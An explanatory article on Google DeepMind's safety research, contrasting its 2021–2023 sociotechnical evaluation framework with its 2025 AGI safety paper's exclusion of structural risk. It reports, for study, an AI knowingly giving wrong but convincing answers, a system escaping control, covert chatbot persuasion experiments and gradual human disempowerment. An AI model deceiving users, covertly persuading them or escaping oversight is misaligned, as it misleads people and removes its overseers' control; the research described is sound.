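# Google DeepMind on AI's effects on society: its sociotechnical evaluation research and its AGI safety paper's exclusion of structural risk

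## What are the two bodies of work, and what do their key terms mean?

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) research laboratory, builds large AI models and publishes research on how such models could cause harm. Between 2021 and 2023, one group of its researchers argued that testing an AI system alone cannot show that it is safe, because its safety also depends on the people who use it and the society around it. In April 2025, a largely different group published the company's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. This second group identified four areas of risk but set aside one of them, "structural risks", which are harms that arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact.

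Google DeepMind researchers called the study of AI's effects on society necessary for safety, but the company's later safety plan leaves out much of that subject. Both positions can hold at once, because the earlier research is mainly about measuring harm and the plan is mainly about reducing it. However, the plan names nobody to take over the structural risks it sets aside.

### Three papers, 2021 to 2025

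On 8 December 2021 DeepMind released three papers on language models, the systems that predict and generate text. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced all three. The first is a study of a large new model called Gopher, the second presents a design that makes such models cheaper to train, and the third is a taxonomy of the harms that language models might cause.

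The taxonomy in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) covers 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language; leaks of private or sensitive information; misinformation; malicious use; harms from conversation with human-like systems; and a mixed group of harms from automation, unequal access and environmental damage. The paper is meant for organisations that build language models, research groups working on ways to reduce the risks, and the wider public. It leaves out any risk that depends on capabilities several years away, which excludes most of the dangers in the 2025 paper.

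In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research to form Google DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023). The 2021 taxonomy therefore appeared under the name DeepMind, and the two later papers under Google DeepMind.

Six months after the merger, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) moved from listing risks to measuring them. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, they proposed a framework with three layers of evaluation, which cover the AI system itself, the people who use it and the wider systems around it. They also collected the safety evaluations that they knew of and looked for gaps. They argued that tests of technical parts such as training data are important but "alone are insufficient to determine whether an AI system is safe". Weidinger and Isaac (2023) made the same point to a general audience in *Evaluating social and ethical risks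 from generative AI*.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent "severe harm", which they define as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. A self-driving car crash falls below this threshold, because fatal car crashes already happen regularly, and the permanent destruction of humanity is far above it. They think society should decide where to set the threshold between the two. They plan for AI systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030.

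Google DeepMind's researchers call their AGI safety paper a research agenda covering the work they judge most important for a company at the front of AI development. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* on 2 April 2025 as a starting point for conversations with the rest of the industry.

### What "sociotechnical" means

A system is sociotechnical when it depends on both people and machines. Road traffic is an example. A car can pass every test in the garage and still be dangerous on the road if the driver is tired or the junction has no lights. The mechanic's inspection is necessary, but it doesn't cover the driver or the junction.

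Weidinger and colleagues took this view of AI partly from safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to assess a whole system by examining how each component could fail and adding up the results. Weidinger and colleagues argue in their 2023 framework that this method fails where software and people interact freely, because some harms come from the interaction. For example, a language model's factual errors may be of greater concern in an application that delivers news than in one that helps people with creative work, so testing the model alone cannot settle how many errors are acceptable.

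### Where "structural risk" comes from

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone use fossil fuels as an everyday example of structural risk. Engines work as their makers intended, and hardly anyone burns petrol to warm the planet, but their emissions warm it anyway, and one driver giving up their car would change almost nothing.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) brought the idea into AI policy. Allan Dafoe, who then directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, later co-wrote the 2025 AGI safety paper. Most analysts at the time of the 2019 article sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended.

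Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system failed. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But a technology can also cause harm earlier in the chain, by changing the situation in which people make decisions.

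They separate the perspectives by asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. Sometimes the risk falls sharply if a malicious user loses access or an engineer takes more care. In many other situations, the risk would stay about the same because the pressures that produced it would remain. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

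AI can change the structure, and the structure can change how people build AI. For instance, AI could make one state's nuclear missiles easier for another state to find, which would give both a reason to escalate early in a crisis. For the other direction, Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that more and better engineers might have helped, but that lowering the risk also meant changing those pressures.

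Shah and colleagues define structural risks more narrowly, as harms that arise when multiple people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The Uber crash hardly fits this definition, since a working brake would have prevented it. They later describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, and whose causes extend over a long enough period to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them.

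Rohin Shah, the lead author, had earlier explained the idea more plainly in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk). Shah wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure primarily as a way of looking at risk, which an analyst can also apply to accidents and misuse. They doubt that it makes sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural", and they would resist turning the perspective into a category. Shah and colleagues do list it as an area of risk, although they add that their areas overlap and are not exhaustive. The difference matters in practice because a company can set aside one category of risk and work on the others, but if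 it sets aside the structural perspective, it will also miss some causes of the misuse and accidents it does work on, such as competition that tempts developers to cut corners.

### The four risk areas of the 2025 paper

Shah and colleagues keep misuse as a category and divide most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called accidents into misalignment and mistakes.

| Risk area | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
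| Misuse | A user deliberately has an AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | An AI system gives convincing answers that it knows to be wrong |
| Mistake | An AI system directly causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that it will | An AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a line in need of maintenance and causes a power cut |
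| Structural risk | Harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control |

Here, a system causes harm "knowingly" if the objectionable reason for its harmful output lies inside the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. A loan-screening model with a learned bias against minority applicants therefore counts as misaligned, so some of the social harms in the 2021 taxonomy are not structural risks in the 2025 sense. By contrast, an AI system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. The word "short" in the definition of a mistake distinguishes it from a structural risk, because the outputs come so close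 together that the surrounding society stays roughly constant.

### Why systemic impact is a different idea

In the 2023 framework, a systemic impact evaluation studies how an AI system affects society, the economy, institutions or the natural environment. The term is easy to confuse with structural risk because many effects fit both. For example, if large amounts of AI-generated text from many companies reduce trust in public information, the effect reaches all of society and no single company could have prevented it.

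The definitions still differ, because systemic impact is defined by where an effect appears and structural risk by what causes it. If one data centre drains a nearby water source to cool its machines, that is a systemic impact, but it is not a structural risk as Shah and colleagues define it, because the owner could prevent the damage alone. Conversely, Shah and colleagues list AI companions that distract individual people from genuine relationships as an example of structural risk. The 2023 framework places a closely related worry, social isolation from overuse of technology, under human interaction evaluation, among the effects that researchers would look for by studying users over time.

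Other writers use these terms loosely. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) recommends a "structural approach" to understanding "systemic risks", and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) links structural risk with the sociotechnical approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists "systemic risks", which arise from widespread deployment, alongside misuse and malfunctions, giving them roughly the place that structure had in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's classification. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) draws on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and complex systems research, which emphasise the scale of the harm. "Systemic risk" in a policy document may therefore mean something wider or narrower than the structural risks that Google DeepMind set aside.

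### Evaluating a risk and mitigating it

Evaluating a risk means measuring it, and mitigating it means reducing it. A doctor evaluates a patient's risk by taking their blood pressure and mitigates it by prescribing tablets. Rae and colleagues already treated the two as separate problems in 2021, when they wrote that researchers lacked good tools for assessing some risks of language models and that mitigations also needed much more work.

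The 2023 framework is mainly about evaluation, which Weidinger and colleagues define as the practice of measuring an AI system's performance or impact. They warn that measurement alone does not make a system safe. Someone has to act on the results, for example by fixing the system, delaying its release or suspending it.

Shah and colleagues focus mainly on mitigation, but their plan against misuse begins with the developer testing whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. If it does not, the developer can argue that the model needs no special safeguards against that danger. If it does, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors use, restricts access and protects the model from theft. The developer then tests these safeguards by attacking them.

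Evaluation and mitigation also require different powers. An AI company could help to measure how its products affect wages in a particular trade without being able to set those wages. The claim that someone must evaluate effects on society is therefore consistent with the claim that an AI developer can do little to mitigate them. A safety plan that provides for neither evaluation nor mitigation is harder to reconcile with the 2023 framework, unless the evaluation happens elsewhere.

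### Three possible explanations

There are at least three possible explanations for the difference between the papers, and more than one could be true. First, separate teams may have written about their own specialities, without either setting a position for the whole company. If so, the papers should share few authors and draw on different research. Second, Google DeepMind may have changed its view after 2023 and stopped treating effects on society as part of safety, in which case its sociotechnical research should have shrunk or lost influence by 2025. Third, the papers may describe a division of labour that both allow, in which the developer tests and secures its models while governments, outside researchers or other parts of the company study the effects on society. This explanation needs evidence that somebody is studying those effects.

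## How did DeepMind's 2021–2023 papers evaluate harm to people and society?

Weidinger and colleagues began work on the 2021 taxonomy in autumn 2020, about two years before ChatGPT's release, and finished it in summer 2021. They collected possible harms from news reports, civil society organisations, and research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies. They added some from their own experience, then grouped all the harms into six areas and noted how the harm in each area comes about.

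| Risk area | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or offensive patterns in the text it learned from | OpenAI's GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
| Information hazards | The model reveals private or dangerous information that it learned or can infer | The chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data |
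| Misinformation | The model assigns a high probability to false or misleading statements | A driver abroad follows a model's wrong account of the traffic rules and causes an accident |
| Malicious uses | Someone uses the model to cause harm on purpose | A fraudster has a model write messages in the style of the victim's relative |
| Human-computer interaction | People trust a system too much because it talks like a person | An anxious user relies on a chatbot that presents itself as a qualified therapist |
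| Automation, access and environment | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others and consume energy and water | Customer-service staff end up checking a model's answers, with less independence and human contact |

The taxonomy also marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Eleven of the 21 risks had already been observed, including every form of discrimination and misinformation on the list. The other ten, including all four malicious uses, needed more research to establish how likely they were. The taxonomy leaves out harms from training the models, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and does not weigh the risks against the benefits.

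### Harms at the scale of society

Some of these risks are hard to see in any single conversation. For example, a model might answer "What is a family?" by describing a man and a woman who marry and have children, which overlooks many families. If large numbers of people use the model to write film scripts and other cultural works, the majority's norms may crowd out everyone else's. People may then adopt those norms in their own writing, which later models will learn from. Weidinger and colleagues described this loop as a possibility but had not observed it.

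DeepMind's researchers also worried that false information could weaken trust between citizens and damage democratic decisions. A model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous here than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on the better model and stop checking it. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this risk.

Text can also cause harm through its volume. In 2017, automated submissions overwhelmed a US Federal Communications Commission public consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The submissions did harm by creating the false impression that many people held a view, which nobody could have detected by reading just one of them. Language models could make such campaigns cheaper.

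The team thought AI was fairly unlikely to cause widespread unemployment in the short to medium term. They were more concerned that it would create a few highly paid jobs in research and many badly paid ones checking models' output. They also worried about writers and artists, because a model could produce substitutes for their work that were different enough to avoid breaching copyright. They acknowledged that cheap substitutes might also give more people access to educational and creative material.

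More uniform language and wider inequality fit the definition of structural risk that Shah and colleagues adopted in 2025, because they can happen without anyone intending them and one company's restraint would do little to prevent them. The flooded consultation fits less well, because someone set out to deceive. The 2021 taxonomy therefore includes harms on both sides of the later boundary between structural risk and misuse.

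### Who should act on the risks

Weidinger and colleagues argued that much of the responsibility falls on the organisations that build language models, because research was turning into products so quickly that outsiders had little time to spot problems. They also pointed out that few people had the skills and computing power to train a model, and only a few groups could examine one in its raw form. The organisation that trained a model often built products on it too.

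DeepMind's researchers did not expect developers to solve every problem themselves. A product designer can keep a digital assistant from acting out a sexist stereotype, but controlling misinformation also requires policymakers, civil society and others. This already loosely divides the work of reducing harm, but it leaves open who should measure it.

By 2021, researchers had done little work on how people interact with powerful chatbots, partly because few researchers had access to one. The team called for methods from outside computer science, such as the fieldwork Marda and Narayan had done on predictive policing in New Delhi.

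A shorter version of the taxonomy appeared in 2022. For the 2023 framework, Weidinger and colleagues combined their list with those of other researchers and extended it from text to images, audio and video. The list still has six areas, but they replaced the one on conversation with a broader one on human autonomy. This new area covers manipulation, emotional dependence and the use of a person's likeness without consent. Loss of trust in public information and the pollution of shared sources such as Wikipedia became separate entries under misinformation.

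### Why testing the parts is not enough

Weidinger and colleagues base the 2023 framework's central argument on system safety, an engineering approach they take from Nancy Leveson's work. This approach treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system work together rather than on any single part. For example, two medicines can each pass their own trials and still harm a patient who takes both.

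Weidinger and colleagues also caution that even a well-designed test measures a stand-in for harm, because people experience the harm outside the test.

Tests of the model are still useful, and the team call them critical. Sometimes they are almost enough on their own. For example, a model that cannot write working malware will be of little help to a hacker in any setting. The argument against relying on these tests alone is strongest for harms that come from ordinary abilities, such as writing fluent text, which every useful language model has.

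Weidinger and colleagues write that interactions between people and AI systems are "often still within the control of AI system developers". For instance, whether a fake image deceives people may depend on whether the application labels it clearly. This harm arises from the interaction between system and user, but one company could prevent it, so it is not a structural risk in the 2025 paper's sense.

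### Capability evaluation

The framework's three layers add context step by step. Researchers can work on all three at once, and none ranks above the others.

In capability evaluation, researchers study the AI system by itself. They may examine its answers, its training data, the filters that block harmful content or the energy it uses. Weidinger and colleagues describe three methods for doing this.

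- **Human annotation:** People judge the system's outputs against set criteria, for example whether an answer is misleading. This captures judgements that software misses, but it is slow and expensive. Annotators rarely represent the wider population, and those paid by the task have a reason to rush. When researchers merge several people's judgements into one label, they can also erase the disagreement of a minority.
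- **Benchmarking:** The system completes a fixed set of tasks, and researchers score its answers. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run throughout training. They are also narrow, and a model can do well on one and badly on another that supposedly measures the same thing. Some models have already seen the answers in their training data.
- **Adversarial testing:** People or other AI systems try to provoke harmful outputs, a practice also known as red teaming. This can uncover surprises, but it depends on the imagination and skill of the testers. New failures typically come to light once the public starts using a system.

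Frequent testing also creates the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Pupils who practise only past papers, for example, may do well in the exam without knowing the subject. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommend using separate tests to guide development and to assure the public, and keeping the second set secret from the developers.

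### Human interaction evaluation

In the second layer, researchers ask whether a system works for its users, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it has unintended effects on people. They also study people who see the system's outputs without having chosen to use it, including annotators who have to read harmful material.

In behavioural experiments, researchers change one factor and measure how people respond. For example, they might test whether making a chatbot more human-like leads people to trust it too much. Such experiments give good evidence of cause and effect, but Weidinger and colleagues warn that the more tightly researchers control a situation, the less it may resemble ordinary life. Small experiments can also miss weak effects, and participants often come from rich, Western countries.

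User research focuses more on a specific product. Researchers interview and survey users, ask them to think aloud or watch them at work, and often find that people use a system in ways its designers did not intend. The findings may not apply to other products. Companies have mostly used this research to improve products and have rarely published results about risk, so there is little to compare a new system with.

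In passive monitoring, researchers observe how people use a released system without intervening. Some effects appear only after the interaction ends. For example, people who practised the board game Go with an AI teacher later played differently. Researchers can monitor many people for a long time, but they can seldom tell what caused a change. A user who grows lonelier while talking to an AI companion may have turned to it because they were already becoming isolated.

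Weidinger and colleagues thought that using AI models to simulate human participants, as some researchers had proposed, was too immature a method to support responsible decisions about AI.

### Systemic impact evaluation

At the third layer, researchers can study a system as large as a national labour market or as small as a single hospital. Some effects appear only when many people use an AI system. For example, ideas could become less varied when everyone consults the same few models. Other effects are too weak to detect in one person but add up across a population.

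A pilot study can give an early indication of an AI system's effects. A hospital might adopt a system while researchers observe how patient care changes, or a company might give it to some employees and compare their productivity with that of employees who don't have it. Weidinger and colleagues caution that a pilot's results can be misleading if the effects reverse when many people use the system. For example, a tool may help the first few job applicants who use it, but their advantage will disappear once everyone has it. A realistic pilot also exposes some people to the system before anyone knows whether it is safe.

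Impact assessments cover wider areas. Before a release, assessors can work through a set of guiding questions about possible harm. Afterwards, they can track indicators such as employment, interview affected groups or collect incident reports. Assessors struggle to show that AI caused a change they observe, because many other things are also changing. Results collected after the release may also come too late to influence how the developer builds the system.

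Forecasts and simulations come earlier but rest on more assumptions. Economists, for example, can compare an AI system's abilities with the tasks in a job. If the two overlap, the worker may become more productive or lose the job, but economists can't tell which from the overlap alone.

The methods therefore have a timing problem, which the framework describes as Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know little about its effects, and by the time they know more, it is harder to change. Developers can update software after release, which eases the dilemma somewhat. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that evaluation has to happen repeatedly, starting when developers plan a system.

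### How a harm becomes a measurement

Nobody can measure "bias" or "misinformation" directly, just as a doctor cannot measure "health" with one instrument. Weidinger and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. **Choose a target.** The evaluator selects a risk, such as bias in an image generator.
2. **Define a metric.** The evaluator picks something observable to represent the risk, such as how often the system draws a nurse as a woman.
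3. **Measure.** The evaluator runs the test and records the result.
4. **Judge.** The evaluator compares the result with a standard of what is fair or safe enough.

The second step can easily go wrong. Blodgett and colleagues examined tests that used pairs of words to detect harmful stereotypes in language models, and found that some of the pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were harmless, so a model could score badly for making a harmless association. An accurate metric can also cover only a small part of the harm, as when a test for bias considers gender but ignores religion, age and disability.

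Weak metrics can last for years because researchers reuse them. In 2019, Huang and colleagues introduced a test for sentiment bias in generated text. OpenAI adapted it for GPT-3, DeepMind expanded its set of prompts for Gopher, and Google used the Gopher prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxic language. Reuse saves time and makes results easier to compare, but a test designed for one purpose may not suit another. Weidinger and colleagues advise evaluators to explain their choices, consult people with different expertise and compare several tests of the same harm.

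The framework calls for a separate metric at each layer, and one of its examples is dangerous biological information. At the first layer, researchers test whether a model can produce it. At the second, they might study how likely people are to assemble a dangerous compound by accident when using the model as a laboratory assistant, or how hard the model makes it for someone to do harm deliberately. At the third, they could model how a new biological hazard would spread. The sociotechnical approach therefore covers the misuse that the 2025 AGI safety paper treats as a central risk, as well as harms such as stereotyping and job losses.

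### Misinformation at all three layers

In May 2023 an AI-generated image that appeared to show an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The damage depended on people believing the image and newsrooms repeating it, as well as on how convincing it was. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main worked example.

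**Capability.** Evaluators can check a model's statements against sources such as Wikipedia. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model repeats falsehoods common in human writing. Neither approach works well for disputed political questions or new events, and few databases are suitable for checking images and video.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much harm an output might do. Hardly anyone will believe a fake video of a cat scuba diving, and a genuine photograph can mislead if somebody attaches it to the wrong event. The team therefore propose two further measures at this layer, which are how credible an output looks and how much it matters to society at that moment. For example, a fake video of police violence may do more damage just before an election. Expert fact-checkers and journalists would have to help define what matters, because it varies from place to place.

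To evaluate **human interaction**, researchers test whether the false content deceives people and whether it changes their beliefs or behaviour. They also need to test the remedies. Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warning labels on some false stories may make people more inclined to believe stories without a label. Testing the labelling software alone would not reveal this harmful side effect, which can occur even when the labels work as designed.

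More recent experiments show that a language model's effect on people's beliefs depends heavily on its instructions and safeguards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue either for or against it. The models substantially changed average belief in both directions. They became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to give only accurate information. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.

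People seldom use a chatbot to have their minds changed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

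Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

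The experiment supports the framework's claim that a capability alone does not determine the harm, but it does not isolate the reason for the gap. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so its users may have heard fewer arguments. The experiment also covered only one policy. Even a one-point shift could decide a close vote if a popular chatbot pushed millions of people in the same direction.

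An evaluation's result also depends on when researchers measure the effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, about a seventh of its original size, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

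**Systemic impact.** *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. To check such a claim, researchers have to study whole populations, and the framework suggests several ways to do this. They could track public trust in the media over time, as others have done for social media. They could estimate how much false AI-generated content people encounter, as Allen and colleagues did for fake news across Americans' phones, computers and televisions. They could also compare places with different access to an AI system. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did this with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, to see whether people contributed less to a shared source of knowledge.

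These studies need time and widespread use of the technology. Researchers can anticipate a loss of public trust before a release but can measure it only afterwards. They also have to identify AI-generated content before they can count it. Weidinger and colleagues note that detection tools often work poorly outside English, and that cropping or resizing an image can damage its watermark, a hidden signal that marks content as synthetic.

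### What the review of existing evaluations found

To find out how much of this work existed, Weidinger and colleagues collected every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included academic papers and online reports that gave results for a generative AI system (one that produces new text, images, audio or video) and either paired a set of inputs with a metric or applied a method such as a user study. The team then sorted the evaluations by output type, risk area and layer, and published the collection.

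They found three gaps, the first in coverage. Evaluations were especially scarce for privacy, dangerous information, human autonomy, and harms to the economy and the environment. Coverage was incomplete even in well-studied areas. Of the 83 evaluations the team counted of how AI systems represent different groups of people, 17% dealt with stereotypes about gender and occupation, and 60 covered only text. They found little on disability, age, religion, nationality or social class.

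The second gap is in context. Most evaluations tested capabilities, and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. The team suspect that AI companies contributed to this imbalance, because the evaluations these companies published when announcing large new models were mainly capability tests.

The third gap is in the type of output. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video. The team point out that this does not reflect where harm is likely. Speech recognition systems were already known to work worse for some dialects than others, but no evaluation checked whether systems that generate speech have the same fault.

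The researchers counted only the methods they knew about and do not claim that their list is complete. Their rules also made a shortage at the third layer more likely by excluding methods not yet applied to generative AI, which removed most earlier research on automation and social media. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, leaving little time for its effects on society to appear. The review is good evidence that developers and regulators lacked ready-made tools in late 2023, but weaker evidence that researchers had neglected these questions.

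The framework's 13 authors and three colleagues returned to the subject in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a conference paper led by Maribeth Rauh. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) cites that paper. The 2026 persuasion experiments show that researchers have since done substantial work at the human interaction layer, at least on persuasion.

### The limits of evaluation

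Weidinger and colleagues accept that even all three layers would miss some harms. Evaluators can test only for harms they think of, and a general-purpose AI system has no fixed set of users or tasks to guide them. Weidinger and colleagues suggest working through imagined uses, starting with the riskiest, and then checking how people use the system in practice.

Some harms are hard to trace even in hindsight. Researchers suspected for years that social media contributed to eating disorders in teenagers before they had evidence of a link. Evaluation could also do harm itself. To test whether a system works equally well for a vulnerable minority, researchers may have to record who belongs to that minority, which can put those people at risk. The framework therefore calls for monitoring after release and a quick way for people to report harm and get a remedy.

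Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation is never neutral, because someone has to decide which harms deserve attention, whose experience counts and how much risk is acceptable. Evaluators who all speak English and live in rich countries may overlook harms elsewhere without noticing that they have made a choice. The team wants evaluators to record such decisions openly, and argues that legitimate bodies, such as expert groups or democratic institutions, should set the thresholds for acceptable performance. Shah and colleagues later took a similar view of the threshold for severe harm.

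The 2023 framework uses the word "safety" for both present harms, such as discrimination, and extreme risks, such as new kinds of cyberattack. According to the paper, researchers who study the two have long worked in separate communities. The paper argues that these risks are converging as AI advances, and it offers the framework's three layers as a way to coordinate the work on both.

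## What did the 2025 AGI safety paper leave out, and on what grounds?

Shah and colleagues planned for far fewer dangers than the 2023 framework covers. They narrowed their subject four times: to severe harm, to AI capabilities they could foresee, to technical measures that fit current AI development, and to misuse and misalignment. Only the last of these limits excludes structural risks by name, although the limit to severe harm would have excluded some of them anyway.

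### Four limits on the subject

The paper's limit to severe harm is based on how people usually make technology safe. Developers release a product in stages, watch for problems, and tighten the safeguards once it is clear what goes wrong. Shah and colleagues think most safety progress should come from this approach, which they call "observe and mitigate", because rules imposed too early can reduce a technology's benefits without making it safer. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought economic gains without making flying more dangerous.

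This method is no use if the first accident is a catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation because they could not risk an experiment. Shah and colleagues want similar caution for AI that could significantly harm humanity. They limit their plan to such cases and acknowledge in a footnote that other risks are important too.

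The threshold also excludes some misalignment from the plan. A loan-screening model that discriminates against minority applicants is misaligned in the paper's sense, but such discrimination already happens regularly, so the plan is not aimed at it.

Researchers who prepare for a danger before they understand it may develop safeguards that turn out to be unworkable or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues therefore postpone work on risks from capabilities that do not yet seem near, such as an AI system's ability to edit its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or intelligence far beyond that of humans. They think waiting is safe because AI abilities tend to grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort, so warning signs should appear first.

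Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, objected that AGI is still too vague a concept for scientists to evaluate rigorously. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company's approach works with more than one definition of AGI. That is a reasonable answer for misuse, since a developer can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without deciding whether it is AGI.

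Shah and colleagues limit their paper to technical measures partly because time may be short. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want safeguards that developers could add to today's methods at short notice. They leave slower research to others, including attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave safely. They also leave out governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements that bind all developers. One company's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead, but stopping such a race requires action from wider society, and the paper describes Google DeepMind's own approach.

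*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a similarly technical scope. It excludes policy research and describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for safety. A technical scope is therefore weak evidence that a paper's authors think society matters less.

### Grouping risks by remedy

Shah and colleagues group risks by the measures that would reduce them. Doctors do something similar when they plan separate treatments for two patients with chest pain, one who needs a heart surgeon and one who needs an antacid.

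This grouping depends mainly on who, if anyone, has bad intent. If a user means harm, the developer has to keep dangerous abilities out of that user's reach. If the AI system works against its developer, the developer needs better training and closer oversight. If neither is an adversary, harm comes from the world's complexity, in the case of mistakes, or from factors such as incentives and culture, in the case of structural risks.

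Shah and colleagues' grouping splits some familiar dangers, including loss of control over AI, which the first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, treats as a single subject. They classify loss of control as misuse if someone deliberately sets an AI system free, and as misalignment if a system escapes control against everyone's wishes. They classify it as a structural risk, and exclude it, if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer steer events.

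Shah and colleagues divide harm to democracy in the same way. They include political persuasion by people who use AI to destabilise a country, but exclude the difficulties that misinformation and growing inequality could create for a democracy when no one is using AI to destabilise it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also argues that misalignment is a property of the AI system itself, so a developer can assess it by examining the model, while assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks also requires looking at the wider setting. Since the paper covers misuse, dependence on context cannot be the only reason it excludes structural risks.

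### What counts as structural

The examples of structural risk in the 2025 paper range from private life to relations between states:

- **Individuals:** AI entertainment and companions could distract people from more genuine activities and relationships. People might lose a sense of achievement as AI does more of their work, or a sense of direction if they no longer know which information to trust.
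- **Societies:** AI could gradually take over political and economic responsibilities. Misinformation and inequality could make democracies harder to run, while AI surveillance could help dictatorships last. If everyone relies on the same assistant for moral decisions, society's values could stop changing. AI systems might also be conscious, which would raise the question of how people should treat them.
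- **The world:** AI could upset the balance between attack and defence, for example by making it easier for attackers to deny responsibility.

Shah and colleagues add that these problems may or may not count as severe harm.

The paper's two definitions of structural risk do not always cover the same harms. In the summary, a harm is structural if no single change to a person or system would have prevented it. In the fuller discussion, a harm is instead structural if nobody intends it and there is plenty of time to counteract it.

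Gradual loss of human control is a good case for comparing the definitions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies without humans in charge would outcompete those that kept them, and could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

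This scenario meets the counterfactual test. If one company refuses to replace its managers with AI, a competitor can take its business, so the refusal changes little. Aligning one system does not solve the problem either, because society can drift even if every AI system does what its owner asks. The scenario also meets the condition on intent, since each company may want only lower costs.

The condition on time is less certain. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, but they point out that economies, cultures and states have previously changed radically within a few years. People might also not notice that they were losing influence over the economy, because it could keep growing.

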